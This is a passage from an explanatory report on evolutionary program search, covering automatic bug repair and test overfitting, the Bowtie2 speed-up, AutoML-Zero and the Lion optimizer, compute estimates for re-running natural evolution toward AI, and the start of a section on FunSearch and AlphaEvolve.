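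One response was to judge patches by something the search had not used, such as a second set of tests or a person's inspection. Durieux, Martinez and colleagues (2015) ran their own versions of GenProg and Kali, and a third system, on 224 bugs in Java programs. Together the three systems "fixed" 41 of the bugs, or 18 per cent, but they treated the correctness of those patches as a separate question. Novice programmers also overfit to tests, and automatic repair sometimes does better than they do.

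Another response was to give the search more information about what good repairs look like. Prophet, which learned from patches people had made to open-source programs, correctly repaired 14 of the 105 bugs used to test GenProg. Other systems specialized in one kind of bug, such as division by zero, which has few sensible repairs. Both approaches replace some of the random search with human knowledge.

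The conference where Qi and colleagues first presented their critique later named it a most influential paper, and they gave a keynote talk on it there in 2025.

### A gene-sequence program made 70 times faster

Genetic improvement has a better record at making programs faster, because the original program can provide the correct outputs to test new versions against. William Langdon and Mark Harman evolved patches to the 50,000 lines of code in Bowtie2, a widely used program that finds where short pieces of DNA belong in a genome. Their paper *Optimising Existing Software with Genetic Programming* reports a version that ran 70 times faster on average and found slightly better matches. Hardware that doubled in speed every two years would take about 12 years to provide the same gain.

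The factor of 70 applies only to single pieces of human DNA, each 36 letters long, from one model of sequencing machine. The test sequences were not used in the search, so the patches had not merely adapted to the training examples, but both sets were the same kind of data. Langdon (2015) also tried the evolved version on paired pieces of DNA from a cancer institute. It was still faster than Bowtie2, and more than four times faster than the program the institute was using. He nevertheless recommends running the search again for each new use.

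Much of the gain probably came from specialization. Bowtie2 handles many kinds of data, and a version for one kind can skip work that the others need. GenProg similarly deleted features that no test used, but here a laboratory with only one kind of data loses nothing if the program becomes worse at the rest, provided that the tests cover everything the laboratory needs.

Other gains have been smaller. Genetic improvement made BarraCUDA, a program that does a similar job on graphics chips, up to three times faster on some data. Its developers adopted the new version, and others have downloaded it regularly.

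### SapFix at Facebook

Facebook began testing an automatic repair system, SapFix, in 2018. It works with Sapienz, a program that looks for crashes in Facebook's Android apps. When Sapienz finds a crash, SapFix may undo the change that caused it or apply a template based on earlier human repairs. If no template fits, it tries small mutations of the code. It then tests the candidate fixes and sends the best to an engineer.

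Facebook's *Finding and fixing software bugs automatically with SapFix and Sapienz* reports that reviewers had accepted some of SapFix's patches, which were then released in the company's apps. Facebook believed this was the first deployment of machine-made repairs in such a large codebase. It did not say how many patches reviewers had rejected. SapFix was running at a smaller scale than Sapienz, which produced hundreds of bug reports a month. Developers fixed about three-quarters of the reported bugs.

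SapFix applies the lesson of GenProg by requiring an engineer to approve every repair. A crash is easy to detect automatically, but deleting the feature that crashes also stops the crash. Evolution plays a modest part in SapFix, which also uses templates and undoes recent changes, both of which reuse decisions that programmers have already made.

### Language models as the source of changes

Language models can write code that the program doesn't already contain, which removes one of GenProg's main limits. Their training on human code also makes their changes more likely than random edits to compile and to look acceptable to a developer. In GenProg's original version, 32 per cent of candidates did not compile, although later restrictions on what it could copy brought this below 10 per cent.

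Brownlee, Callan and colleagues compared the two kinds of edit directly in *Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models* (2023). Up to 75 per cent more patches passed the tests when a language model proposed the changes than when the search inserted existing code. But the model's patches were less varied, and the fastest version of the program came from the traditional edits. The models of 2023 were far weaker than today's, so the result is better evidence for the value of variety than for which method would work better now.

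Progress in repair is easier to see. SWE-bench is a collection of real problems reported in open-source Python projects, and a patch must pass tests that the model does not see. The best model solved about 2 per cent of the problems in 2023. By late 2025, leading models were solving about 80 per cent of a subset that people had checked for fairness. GenProg correctly repaired 2 per cent of the bugs in its own benchmark. The two sets of bugs are not equally hard, and SWE-bench gives the model a written description of the problem, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

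Language models still need some kind of fitness function. *Towards Objective-Tailored Genetic Improvement* points out that a traditional search measures every improvement it reports, while a language model can offer a change that makes the program slower or wrong. *Assured LLM-Based Software Engineering* therefore uses the model to propose changes within genetic improvement, and automatic filters to reject bad ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which works on a similar principle, has sped up some of the low-level routines that AI models run on. Hidden tests reduce overfitting but can't rule it out, because they can be as incomplete as visible ones.

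### Could this reverse Wirth's law?

Genetic programming could probably close the gap for a while in programs that spend most of their time on one heavy calculation, because the result is easy to check and a small part of the code determines the running time. But programmers can use up the available speed-ups, so the improvement would not continue indefinitely. After a 53,292-fold speed-up, Schardl's matrix program could become at most 2.4 times faster on the same processor without a method that needs less arithmetic.

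Office programs, websites and phone apps are harder to speed up. If one routine takes half of a program's running time, making that routine a thousand times faster only halves the total. In a program with 20 slightly wasteful layers, removing most of the waste requires redesigning many layers together, a much larger change than copying or deleting a few statements. A language model can attempt such a redesign, but the test suite must then be good enough to show that nothing important has been lost.

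Genetic improvement also can't determine which features are worth keeping, and Wirth thought unnecessary ones were part of the problem. The search has to preserve any feature the tests cover, but it may delete untested features that people use. Bowtie2 became so much faster partly because its users could specify exactly which job they wanted it to do.

Whether software gets optimized may depend more on cost than on technique. Neil Thompson, who co-wrote Leiserson's paper, told MIT CSAIL that companies like Google and Amazon can earn large returns from small improvements because they run the same software on so many machines. For most other programs, an engineer's time has cost more than the computing it would save. Automatic optimization could make those programs worth tuning too. However, language models also make it cheaper to add features, and vendors who spend the savings on features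 will keep their software slow.

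## Evolving learning algorithms with AutoML-Zero and Lion

Programs that train neural networks are better suited to evolution than most software. They can be very short, and a computer can score one automatically by training a small network with it and testing the network on new examples. Google researchers published two searches for such programs, in 2020 and 2023. Both relied on random edits, not on changes proposed by a language model.

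### Starting from empty programs

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to evolve a whole learning algorithm from simple mathematical operations. Each candidate program has three functions. Setup prepares the memory, for instance by filling in starting weights. Predict receives an example, such as a list of numbers describing an image, and writes its answer to a fixed place in memory. Learn then receives the correct answer and can change the weights. To score a candidate, the computer runs Setup once, alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples, then runs Predict alone on new examples. The candidate's fitness is its median result over several tasks.

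The programs could use 65 operations that students typically learn by the end of high school, such as adding two numbers, taking a sine or multiplying a matrix by a vector. Real and colleagues left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, adjusts each weight according to the gradient, the rate at which the error changes with that weight. Evolution therefore had to find a way to both calculate the gradient and use it.

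In the main experiments, every program in the population began empty. In each cycle, the computer picked ten programs at random, copied the best one and usually mutated the copy. A mutation inserted or removed an instruction, changed one of its inputs, or replaced a whole function with random instructions. The new program replaced the oldest one in the population, even if that one performed well. Crossover, which Koza relied on, did not help in early tests.

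The main experiments ran on 10,000 processor cores for five days, equivalent to about 137 years on one core. In their entry for the Humies prize, Real and colleagues wrote that a single experiment evaluated a trillion algorithms.

Both computing power and better search methods mattered. In a smaller version of the experiment, none of 30 runs with the basic method beat a plain neural network. Just over half of runs did after the team made four changes, including recognizing programs equivalent to earlier ones and abandoning weak candidates early.

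### Rediscovering gradient descent

The most striking result was that evolution rediscovered backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients in a network with several layers. Real and colleagues generated data with small two-layer "teacher" networks and scored programs on how well they reproduced the teachers' answers. When there was only one teacher, the evolved program simply contained that teacher's weights. With many teachers, no fixed set of weights would work, and the evolved program learned the weights by backpropagation. A cleaned-up version of that program has only 14 instructions.

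However, the team helped this search a lot by allowing only the operations that a two-layer network trained by gradient descent needs, and by fixing the length of each function. Predict had three instructions, chosen from three operations, and Learn had nine, chosen from eight. Evolution still had to put the instructions in a working order and connect them correctly.

A second experiment allowed 58 operations in Predict and Learn. Each task was to distinguish two kinds of object in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny labelled photographs. The first useful programs were simple formulas with fixed weights. A flawed version of gradient descent followed, then a correct one, then refinements. As with Koza's filter, many of the intermediate steps improved the score.

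The best program classified 84.06 per cent of the test images correctly. A hand-designed two-layer network managed 82.22 per cent and a simpler linear method 77.65 per cent, after the team had spent as much computation on tuning them as on evolving and tuning the winner. If *x* is the image and *u* a list of small random numbers, the evolved program calculates its answer as

(*x* + *u*)ᵀ *W* (*x* − *u*)

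where *W* is a table of weights. This multiplies the image's features together in pairs, with some noise added. The program also scales every gradient to the same length, and it makes its final predictions with the sum of all the weights it has had during training. Removing that sum cost 4.1 percentage points of accuracy, more than removing any of the other features.

Researchers already knew all these techniques. In a blog post about the work, Real and Liang (2020) acknowledged that they had "yet to evolve fundamentally new algorithms".

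### How the tasks and operations shaped the result

Real and colleagues also changed the tasks to see whether different algorithms would evolve. To save time, they started these runs from the two-layer network instead of empty programs.

| Change to the task | What evolved | Runs with the change | Runs without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 training examples instead of 800 | Random noise inside the network, which discourages memorizing | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
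| 10 passes through the examples instead of 100 | Learning steps that shrink during training | 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| 10 kinds of object instead of 2 | A step size calculated from the average weight | 24 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The first two are sensible responses that people had also found. The team could not explain the third.

The choice of operations limited what evolution could find, no matter how much computing power it had. The programs handled one example at a time, so they could not use methods that compare examples within a batch. They had no loops, so evolution had to discover each layer of a deeper network separately. They also could not express convolution, a technique crucial to the best image classifiers.

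A richer set of operations would remove some of the limits but make good programs rarer. Even with a restricted set, only about one random program in ten million was good enough at fitting a straight-line relationship. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on that problem. Real and Liang report that good programs could be as rare as one in 10^12, and that evolution could be tens of thousands of times faster than random search. This fits Stimpson's finding that selection helps more as solutions become rarer.

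Researchers also had to correct some of the evolved programs by hand. These programs calculated their step size from a quantity that happened to have a suitable value on the small training tasks but not on larger images, where accuracy could drop sharply. The researchers had to find the lines responsible and replace them with a constant they could tune.

### The search that produced Lion

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched only for a better optimizer. They supplied the network and its gradients, and started with a population of copies of AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models. For each weight, AdamW keeps a running average *m* of the gradient and a running average *v* of the squared gradient. At every step, it changes the weight in proportion to *m*/√*v* and also shrinks it slightly, which is called weight decay.

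Starting from AdamW made the search much easier. When the team tried over two million random programs on a test task that needed little compute, the best was significantly worse than AdamW.

Evolution could build programs from 45 mathematical functions. The search scored each candidate by training a small model for up to 20 minutes on one of Google's TPU v2 chips. Each run used 100 chips for about three days and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but tested only 20,000 to 30,000, because most of the others were equivalent to earlier ones. With repeated runs, the search took about 3,000 chip-days, or eight years on a single chip.

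The training runs the optimizer was meant for could still be more than 10,000 times larger than these tests. Programs often kept improving on the small tasks after they had started to get worse on larger ones. The team therefore retested promising programs on tasks about 10 times larger, and only those that beat the baseline there advanced to tasks 100 times larger.

### From an evolved program to a three-line rule

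About 70 per cent of the statements in the evolved programs had no effect, and software removed them automatically. The researchers then simplified the winning program further:

1. They deleted two functions that altered the gradient, because the optimizer worked just as well without them.
2. They deleted a hyperbolic cosine whose result the program overwrote before using it.
3. The program squared *m*, took the square root and divided *m* by the result. This gives +1 if *m* is positive and −1 if it is negative, so they replaced these steps with the sign function.
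4. The program kept a second quantity, *v*. With rounded constants, it calculated *m* = 0.9*v* + 0.1*g* from the gradient *g*, and then replaced *v* with 1.1*m* − 0.1*g*. Substituting the first formula into the second gives 0.99*v* + 0.01*g*, an ordinary running average, so one stored quantity is enough.

The result was Lion, short for "EvoLved Sign Momentum". If *w* is a weight, *m* the stored average, η the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay, each step is:

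*c* = 0.9*m* + 0.1*g*

*w* ← *w* − η(sign(*c*) + λ*w*)

*m* ← 0.99*m* + 0.01*g*

Apart from weight decay, Lion moves every weight by the same amount, η, whether its gradient is large or small. It stores one number for each weight, where AdamW stores two. For one image model, this cut the number of chips needed from 16 to 8.

People had already designed optimizers that use only the sign, including signSGD in 2018. Unlike them, Lion gives the latest gradient ten times as much weight in the current step as in the stored average. When Chen and colleagues used the same average for both, the image classifiers they trained did worse than those trained with AdamW.

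### The savings that Chen and colleagues reported

The largest reported saving was in image classification, where a model trained with Lion matched a larger one trained with AdamW while using a third to a fifth of the computation, depending on the test. In image generation, Lion reached AdamW's final quality in 2.3 times fewer steps. On two fairly small text datasets, Lion trained language models 1.5 to 2 times faster, and the advantage seemed to grow with model size.

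Lion's advantage disappeared in the test closest to commercial practice. Chen and colleagues trained language models with up to 7.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens from a much larger collection, and the models trained with Lion predicted text no better than those trained with the standard optimizer. The Lion-trained models did slightly better on a set of language tasks, but the researchers considered text prediction arguably the more reliable measure. They suggested that optimizers differ less when datasets are large and high-quality.

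### Independent comparisons

Later tests on language models mostly support the result less favorable to Lion. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned each of 11 optimizers separately and found that Lion was at most 5 per cent slower than AdamW and sometimes a little faster. But Lion did worse relative to AdamW as models grew, the opposite of the trend Chen and colleagues had seen.

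Differences in tuning may explain some of the disagreement. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in a widely used AdamW recipe could double its speed, so a new optimizer can look twice as fast just because the old one was poorly tuned. Chen and colleagues did tune AdamW's learning rate and weight decay, but Wen's group also tuned other settings, such as the batch size (the amount of data processed at each step).

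Batch size matters for Lion because the sign function is sensitive to noise, and larger batches give less noisy gradients. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained 2,900 models. They found that larger batches helped Lion greatly in models with 124 million parameters, where it could beat AdamW, but that at 720 million parameters Lion "scale[d] poorly" even with large batches.

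More recent results are also mixed. *PowerStep* (2026), which introduces a rival optimizer, reports that Lion came close to AdamW on two language models at its recommended learning rate, but became unstable at rates where AdamW remained stable. Bolatov, Shulgin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizers for Diffusion Models*, tested both optimizers on models that learn to reconstruct corrupted data. Lower scores are better in every row.

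| Task and measure | AdamW | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text, bits per character | 1.815 | 1.851 |
| Molecules, perplexity (uncertainty of predictions) | 2.072 | 2.068 |
| News sentences, perplexity | 68.2 | Training failed in two of three runs |
| Faces, distance from real images | 6.88 | 11.52 |

Lion's only win was by 0.2 per cent. The result for faces conflicts with the 2.3-fold saving that Chen and colleagues measured in image generation, although they used larger images, where Lion's advantage was greatest.

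Hand-designed optimizers have done better. The fastest in Wen's comparison, including Muon and SOAP, treat a layer's weights as a matrix instead of adjusting each weight separately. They were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on small models, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports a 20 to 30 per cent gain at that size from a modified Muon. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW on models with several billion parameters.

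The search that produced Lion would have been unlikely to find SOAP. SOAP builds on Shampoo, a hand-designed optimizer, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their 45 functions could not express advanced methods such as Shampoo. Starting the search from AdamW also favoured rules similar to AdamW. As with AutoML-Zero, the building blocks people chose limited what evolution could discover.

### How much progress evolution can take credit for

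These two searches account for almost none of the measured algorithmic progress in language models. AutoML-Zero rediscovered known methods on tiny tasks. Lion appeared in 2023, near the end of the period that Ho et al. and Gundlach et al. studied. None of the inventions in Gundlach et al.'s reconstruction came from evolutionary search.

Even on a generous estimate, Lion accounts for only a small share of algorithmic progress. If every developer had adopted it and halved their training compute, the gain would equal about eight months of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated. On a logarithmic scale, it would be 7 per cent of the 22,000-fold improvement that Epoch AI estimates for 2014 to 2023. The independent tests suggest that Lion actually saves close to no compute for large language models. Most developers also kept using AdamW. Wen and colleagues mention Kimi K2 as a notable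 exception, but it used a version of Muon.

Google adopted Lion outside language models, in a system that predicts which search advertisements people will click. Lion also saves memory, which can let a developer train a model on fewer chips, but FLOP-based estimates of algorithmic progress do not include that benefit.

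## The cost of repeating natural evolution

Artificial evolution has so far produced circuits, short programs and small changes to existing code. The main reason to think it could lead to general intelligence, given enough computing power, is that natural evolution produced the human brain without a programmer or a plan. Brian Atkins relied on this argument in 1998 when he proposed evolving a mind inside a simulated world.

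In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argued from two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence mechanically and without miracles. The second is that if evolution could do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long, by which he meant within centuries. People have some foresight, which evolution lacks, so they should be able to do it much faster. Chalmers noted that someone could object that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complex to duplicate.

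People could build AI without copying evolution's method. Chalmers listed artificial evolution as one of several routes, along with machine learning and simulating a brain neuron by neuron. He also thought software was a bigger bottleneck than hardware, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Of these routes, artificial evolution is the one where more hardware might make up for not having those algorithms.

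Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two versions of the argument from evolution. The first is that evolution produced intelligence, so creating it is not extremely hard, and engineers will probably manage it by some method. This version works only with a further reason to trust the engineers, and anyone who trusts them enough does not need evolution as evidence. The second is that computers will soon be fast enough to carry out as much selection as nature did, and a search of that size would produce similar results. This is a claim about computing power, so it can be quantified.

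### Counting nervous systems

Shulman and Bostrom first decided which parts of evolution a computer would have to repeat. They left out bacteria, since engineers have electricity and don't need to reinvent the chemistry of the cell. They counted neurons because evaluating the fitness function usually takes the most computation in an evolutionary search, and testing an animal's intelligence probably means simulating its brain.

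About 10^19 insects are alive today. If each had the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, which is a generous assumption, they would have 10^24 neurons between them. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to cover all other animals. Human brains hardly affect the total, because the people alive before agriculture had fewer than 10^18 neurons altogether.

The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how detailed the model is. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP per simulated second, and a realistic electrical model takes 1.2 million. The most detailed models need up to 10,000 times more than the electrical model, while models that treat groups of neurons together might need a thousand times less than the simple one. The range is therefore roughly 1 to 10^10 FLOP per simulated second for each neuron.

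Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a computer would need to run at 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year. Bostrom used the same range in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The upper bound follows from their assumptions, but the neuron model that needs the least computation gives a lower bound of 10^34, a thousand times higher than the one they published.

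The best-known later estimate is from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which forecast when developers could afford to train an AI system with as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes her reasoning. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time.

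| Step | Shulman and Bostrom's assumptions | Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| Animals or neurons alive at once | 10^25 neurons | 10^21 animals |
| FLOP per second for each | 1 to 10^10 | 10^4 |
| FLOP per second for all | 10^25 to 10^35 | 10^25 |
| Duration | a billion years, or 3 × 10^16 seconds | 10^16 seconds |
| Total FLOP | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 | 10^41 |

Shulman and Bostrom gave the speed of a computer that runs for a year, whereas Cotra gave a total amount of computation, so their figures are easy to confuse. When the speed is converted to a total, Cotra's figure is close to the lowest that Shulman and Bostrom's assumptions allow. A realistic electrical model of every neuron would require more than a million times as much computation.

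*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, describes how Ege Erdil estimated the total from energy instead. He started with the energy the Earth receives from the sun each year and the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit of information. He then adjusted for the fact that real systems are far less efficient than this minimum and that most sunlight plays no part in evolution. The result was 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical minimum with the efficiency of a human brain, and then of a whole human body, and got upper bounds of 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 FLOP. These are close to Cotra's figure, but they also depend on a guess about how many FLOP a brain's activity is equivalent to, so they are only a partial check.

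### Bodies and surroundings

All the estimates based on neurons leave out the animals' environment. Sempere objected that a neuron's behaviour depends on what it is exposed to, so a computer would have to simulate that too, just as a program learning Go needs a simulated board.

How much computation this adds depends on how detailed the world has to be. Sempere suggested the game Minecraft as a low estimate. It needs a machine capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running such a machine for a billion years would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which is negligible next to Cotra's 10^41. But one copy of the game could not hold 10^21 animals. If every animal needed its own copy, the total would be 5 × 10^48 FLOP, or 50 million times Cotra's figure. For the surroundings to take no more computation than the brains, each worm's body and everything it touches would have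 to be simulated with at most 10,000 FLOP per second.

At the other extreme, a blogger called meanderingmoose estimated that simulating every atom would take 10^60 FLOP. Even that is probably too low, since it is based on only one FLOP per atom per second.

Shulman and Bostrom doubted that a good environment for evolving intelligence would look much like nature. A simpler world designed to reward abstract reasoning might work better, and some AI programs already learn in worlds made only of mathematics or simple games. Shulman and Bostrom also considered giving the evolving programs robot bodies, which would make a simulated world unnecessary. But robots operate in real time, so repeating the important developments might take millions of years.

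### What a directed search could save

Much of natural selection has nothing to do with intelligence. Animals and their parasites, for example, evolve in response to each other without either becoming cleverer. A larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from learning. The same lethal mutations also keep recurring. An engineer could avoid some of this waste by selecting for intelligence directly, using tests much shorter than an animal's life and making them gradually harder.

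Shulman and Bostrom thought such changes would cut the computation needed by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but could not say whether the number was 5, 10 or 25. The argument from evolutionary algorithms depends heavily on this number, and smaller searches give some reason for caution. PushGP failed even on Spin Words, where partial solutions earned little credit, and nobody has written a series of tests that leads in small steps from a worm's abilities to a person's.

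The engineer would also have to choose which designs the search can build. Ahuja and Schmidt report Jennifer Lin's objection that evolution searched a much larger space of designs than AI researchers do, including brains whose structure changes during life. Nobody knows how to specify that space. A search for minds could miss a necessary design that its operations cannot express, as AutoML-Zero missed convolution.

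### How long the computation would take

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for the 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Cotra's figure is 2 × 10^14 times as large. If computation grows by a factor of *g* each year, closing that gap takes ln(2 × 10^14)/ln *g* years. This is about 20 years if training compute grows fivefold a year, and between 18 and 24 years over Epoch AI's range of four- to sixfold growth. If budgets stay fixed and only hardware price-performance improves, by a factor of 1.49 a year, it takes 83 years.

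| Total computation required | FLOP | Years at fivefold growth | Years at 1.49-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's figure, cut by a factor of 10^10 | 10^31 | 6 | 25 |
| Cotra's figure, cut by a factor of 10^5 | 10^36 | 13 | 54 |
| Cotra's figure | 10^41 | 20 | 83 |
| Erdil's energy estimate | 10^45 | 26 | 106 |
| Cotra's animals, each with its own Minecraft | 5 × 10^48 | 31 | 127 |
| Shulman and Bostrom's upper figure, run for a year | 3 × 10^51 | 35 | 143 |

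Runs larger than Grok 4's may exist, but one ten times larger would shorten the wait by only 1.4 years at the faster rate and 5.8 years at the slower one.

The 20-year figure is not realistic. Over that time, better chips would increase compute by a factor of about 3,500, and the remaining factor of 57 billion would have to come from buying more chips and running them for longer. A training run that costs $100 million today would then cost nearly $6 × 10^18, tens of thousands of times what the world produces in a year. Epoch AI expects that growth in compute could slow much sooner, after 2027, if training runs stop getting longer. It attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs.

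Shulman and Bostrom made a similar comparison in 2012. The fastest supercomputer then ran at 10^16 FLOP per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate, reaching even their lowest published figure would take 100 years. They doubted that a directed search would reduce the computation enough to make the argument from evolutionary algorithms work.

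Progress in AI algorithms would not automatically shorten these waits either. The halving times measured for language models mostly concern networks trained by gradient descent, and there is no comparable evidence that evolutionary search is becoming more efficient nearly as fast.

### Whether evolution was lucky

These calculations assume that evolution would probably produce intelligence again with the same resources. Its success on Earth is weak evidence for this. Shulman and Bostrom compare a universe in which intelligence evolves on most planets with life and one in which it evolves on only one such planet in 10^1000. In both, every civilization finds that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet, because observers exist only where it did. If success is as rare as in the second universe, repeating Earth's history once would almost certainly fail.

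Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Suppose a coin toss decides how many people exist, with heads producing ten people and tails a thousand, each in a numbered room. You know the setup and find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads but only 1 per cent are after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence also favours possibilities with more people. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you consider your room number. The two effects cancel, so the probability of heads is one-half.

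The self-indication assumption strongly supports the evolutionary argument. If intelligence evolves easily, far more observers like us should exist, so under this assumption our existence is overwhelming evidence that it does. Shulman and Bostrom were wary of settling a question about biology with so little biological evidence. The same reasoning also makes it certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, as long as the prior probability of this was above zero.

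Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence is not evidence that intelligence evolves easily, since all intelligent observers would find that intelligence had evolved. Abilities that evolved outside the human line are better evidence, because we could exist without them. Octopuses use tools and have good memories, yet their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants also became intelligent on separate branches. So evolution probably did not need extraordinary luck to get from the first simple brains to fairly clever animals.

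Luck could still have mattered at several stages. An octopus's brain may work in a way that could never lead to human-level intelligence, just as a chess program can't be extended to do everything else. Shulman and Bostrom also treated nervous systems as having evolved only once, in which case their evolution could have been arbitrarily unlikely. Biologists dispute that single origin. Scientific American's *Did Neurons Evolve Twice?* describes the debate, in which comb jellies are central. If neurons arose twice, luck at that stage becomes less likely. Human-level intelligence has appeared only once, but that may be because the first species to reach it prevents others from following.

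The timing of evolution is further evidence of how much luck it needed. The physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson studied "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. If intelligence requires *n* such steps in sequence, the chance of completing them all within time *t* is proportional to *t*^*n*. Intelligence evolved on Earth about 4.5 billion years into a habitable period of about 5.6 billion, so among planets that succeed, the share that finish as early is (4.5/5.6)^*n*. This is about 21 per cent for seven steps and about 1 per cent for 20. A history with hundreds of lucky steps is therefore very unlikely, though a few extremely lucky ones remain possible. The model also suggests that at most one hard step has occurred since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

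This reasoning overlooks the possibility that a poor kind of nervous system evolves quickly on most planets and prevents better kinds from replacing it. Planets where intelligence evolved would then show no unusual delay, and we could not infer from the timing how rare they were. An artificial search could get stuck in the same way, although engineers could restart it with a different design.

Erdil estimated that correcting for luck would raise the computation required by at most six orders of magnitude, to about 10^47 FLOP. He used a model by Hanson in which only one planet in 10^20 produces a civilization that spreads through space. The correction need not be a factor of 10^20, because under the hard-steps formula the chance of success rises steeply with running time. With six hard steps, running one simulation *k* times as long multiplies that chance by *k*^6, so running it about 2,200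 times as long is enough to offset the one-in-10^20 odds. With three steps, it would have to run nearly 5 million times as long. Erdil also argued that no correction may be needed if all the abilities that matter for general intelligence evolved within the last 10 million years, because the last hard step in the model came much earlier.

### AI without repeating evolution

Cotra gave her evolutionary estimate a weight of 10 per cent and treated it as a rough upper bound, because she expected other methods to need less computation. Marius Hobbhahn, who considers evolutionary algorithms inefficient, would lower the weight to 3 per cent. Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach, arguing that new kinds of algorithm make it irrelevant how much computation the old ones need.

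Recent events suggest that general AI will come first from methods that need less computation than repeating evolution. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra's report with predicting the current AI boom but says its central forecast of general AI in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. Most current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s, long before anyone could afford 10^41 FLOP.

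Cotra estimates that animal brains together performed 10^25 FLOP every second, so Grok 4's entire training run used as much computation as 50 seconds of evolution. This does not mean that gradient descent is trillions of times better than natural selection at producing intelligence from nothing, because language models learn from text that people wrote and so start with much of what evolved minds had already worked out.

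## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, where a language model writes the mutations

Language models are trained on code that people wrote, so they can propose more sensible changes to a program than random editing. Language-model-guided evolution uses a model to write the mutations and keeps the rest of genetic programming. Google DeepMind built the two best-known systems, FunSearch in 2023 and AlphaEvolve in 2025.

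### How the loop works

To start AlphaEvolve, a user supplies a complete program, marks the parts that may change and writes a fitness function that returns one or more scores. The program can be crude, with functions that only return a constant. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the cycle that the computer then repeats:

1. It picks a parent from a database of earlier programs, and a few other programs as inspiration.
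2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background the user has added, such as equations or research papers.
3. A language model replies with an edit, which consists of passages to find in the parent and new passages to put in their place.
4. The computer applies the edit and scores the new program. It can run quick tests first, so that only promising programs go on to slow ones.
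5. It stores the new program and its scores in the database, where later prompts can draw on them.

If the database always supplied the highest-scoring program, the population would soon consist of near copies of it. To preserve variety, AlphaEvolve's database combines ideas from two methods. One divides the population into "islands" that evolve mostly apart, much as Koza's programs did on 64 processors. The other, MAP-Elites, sorts programs into kinds and keeps the best of each, so an unusual program can survive even if programs of a more common kind score higher.

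Scoring programs on several measures also helps, even when the user cares about only one. Novikov and colleagues suggest programs that do well on different measures tend to have different structures, which gives the language model more ideas to combine. Lexicase selection keeps specialists in the population for a similar reason.

### What changes when the proposer knows code

Novikov and colleagues illustrate the method with an edit to an image classifier. In one step, the model increases the number of layer blocks from three to six, replaces the optimizer with AdamW, and writes an explanation of why both changes should help. A search with random edits would have to assemble AdamW from arithmetic, whereas the language model can insert it by name.

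The model can also change several parts of a program at once so that they fit together. That avoids the half-finished programs that earned PushGP little credit on Spin Words. Unlike the search that produced Lion, the model isn't limited to a list of permitted operations and can use anything in the programming language, including existing libraries.

As a result, the search needs far fewer candidates than the 120 million that a PushGP run could test. FunSearch used millions of proposals from a language model, and AlphaEvolve needs only thousands. With so few, AlphaEvolve can spend around 100 hours of computing time testing each candidate, while FunSearch needed tests that took at most 20 minutes.

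But each proposal takes much more computation than a random edit. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP for every token it writes, so an edit with 5,000 tokens of reasoning and code would take 10^15 FLOP. The day-long PushGP run described earlier used the same amount, so one proposal has to achieve as much as a whole run of random edits to use computation as efficiently. A single proposal from GPT-4o probably did achieve that much on Spin Words.

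### FunSearch and the cap set problem

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points, each with *n* coordinates that are 0, 1 or 2, that contains no line. Three different points form a line if their coordinates add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. With two coordinates there are nine points, and the largest cap set has four of them. With eight coordinates there are 6,561 points and about 7 million lines, so nobody can check every possible collection. Before FunSearch, the largest cap set mathematicians had found with eight coordinates had 496 points.

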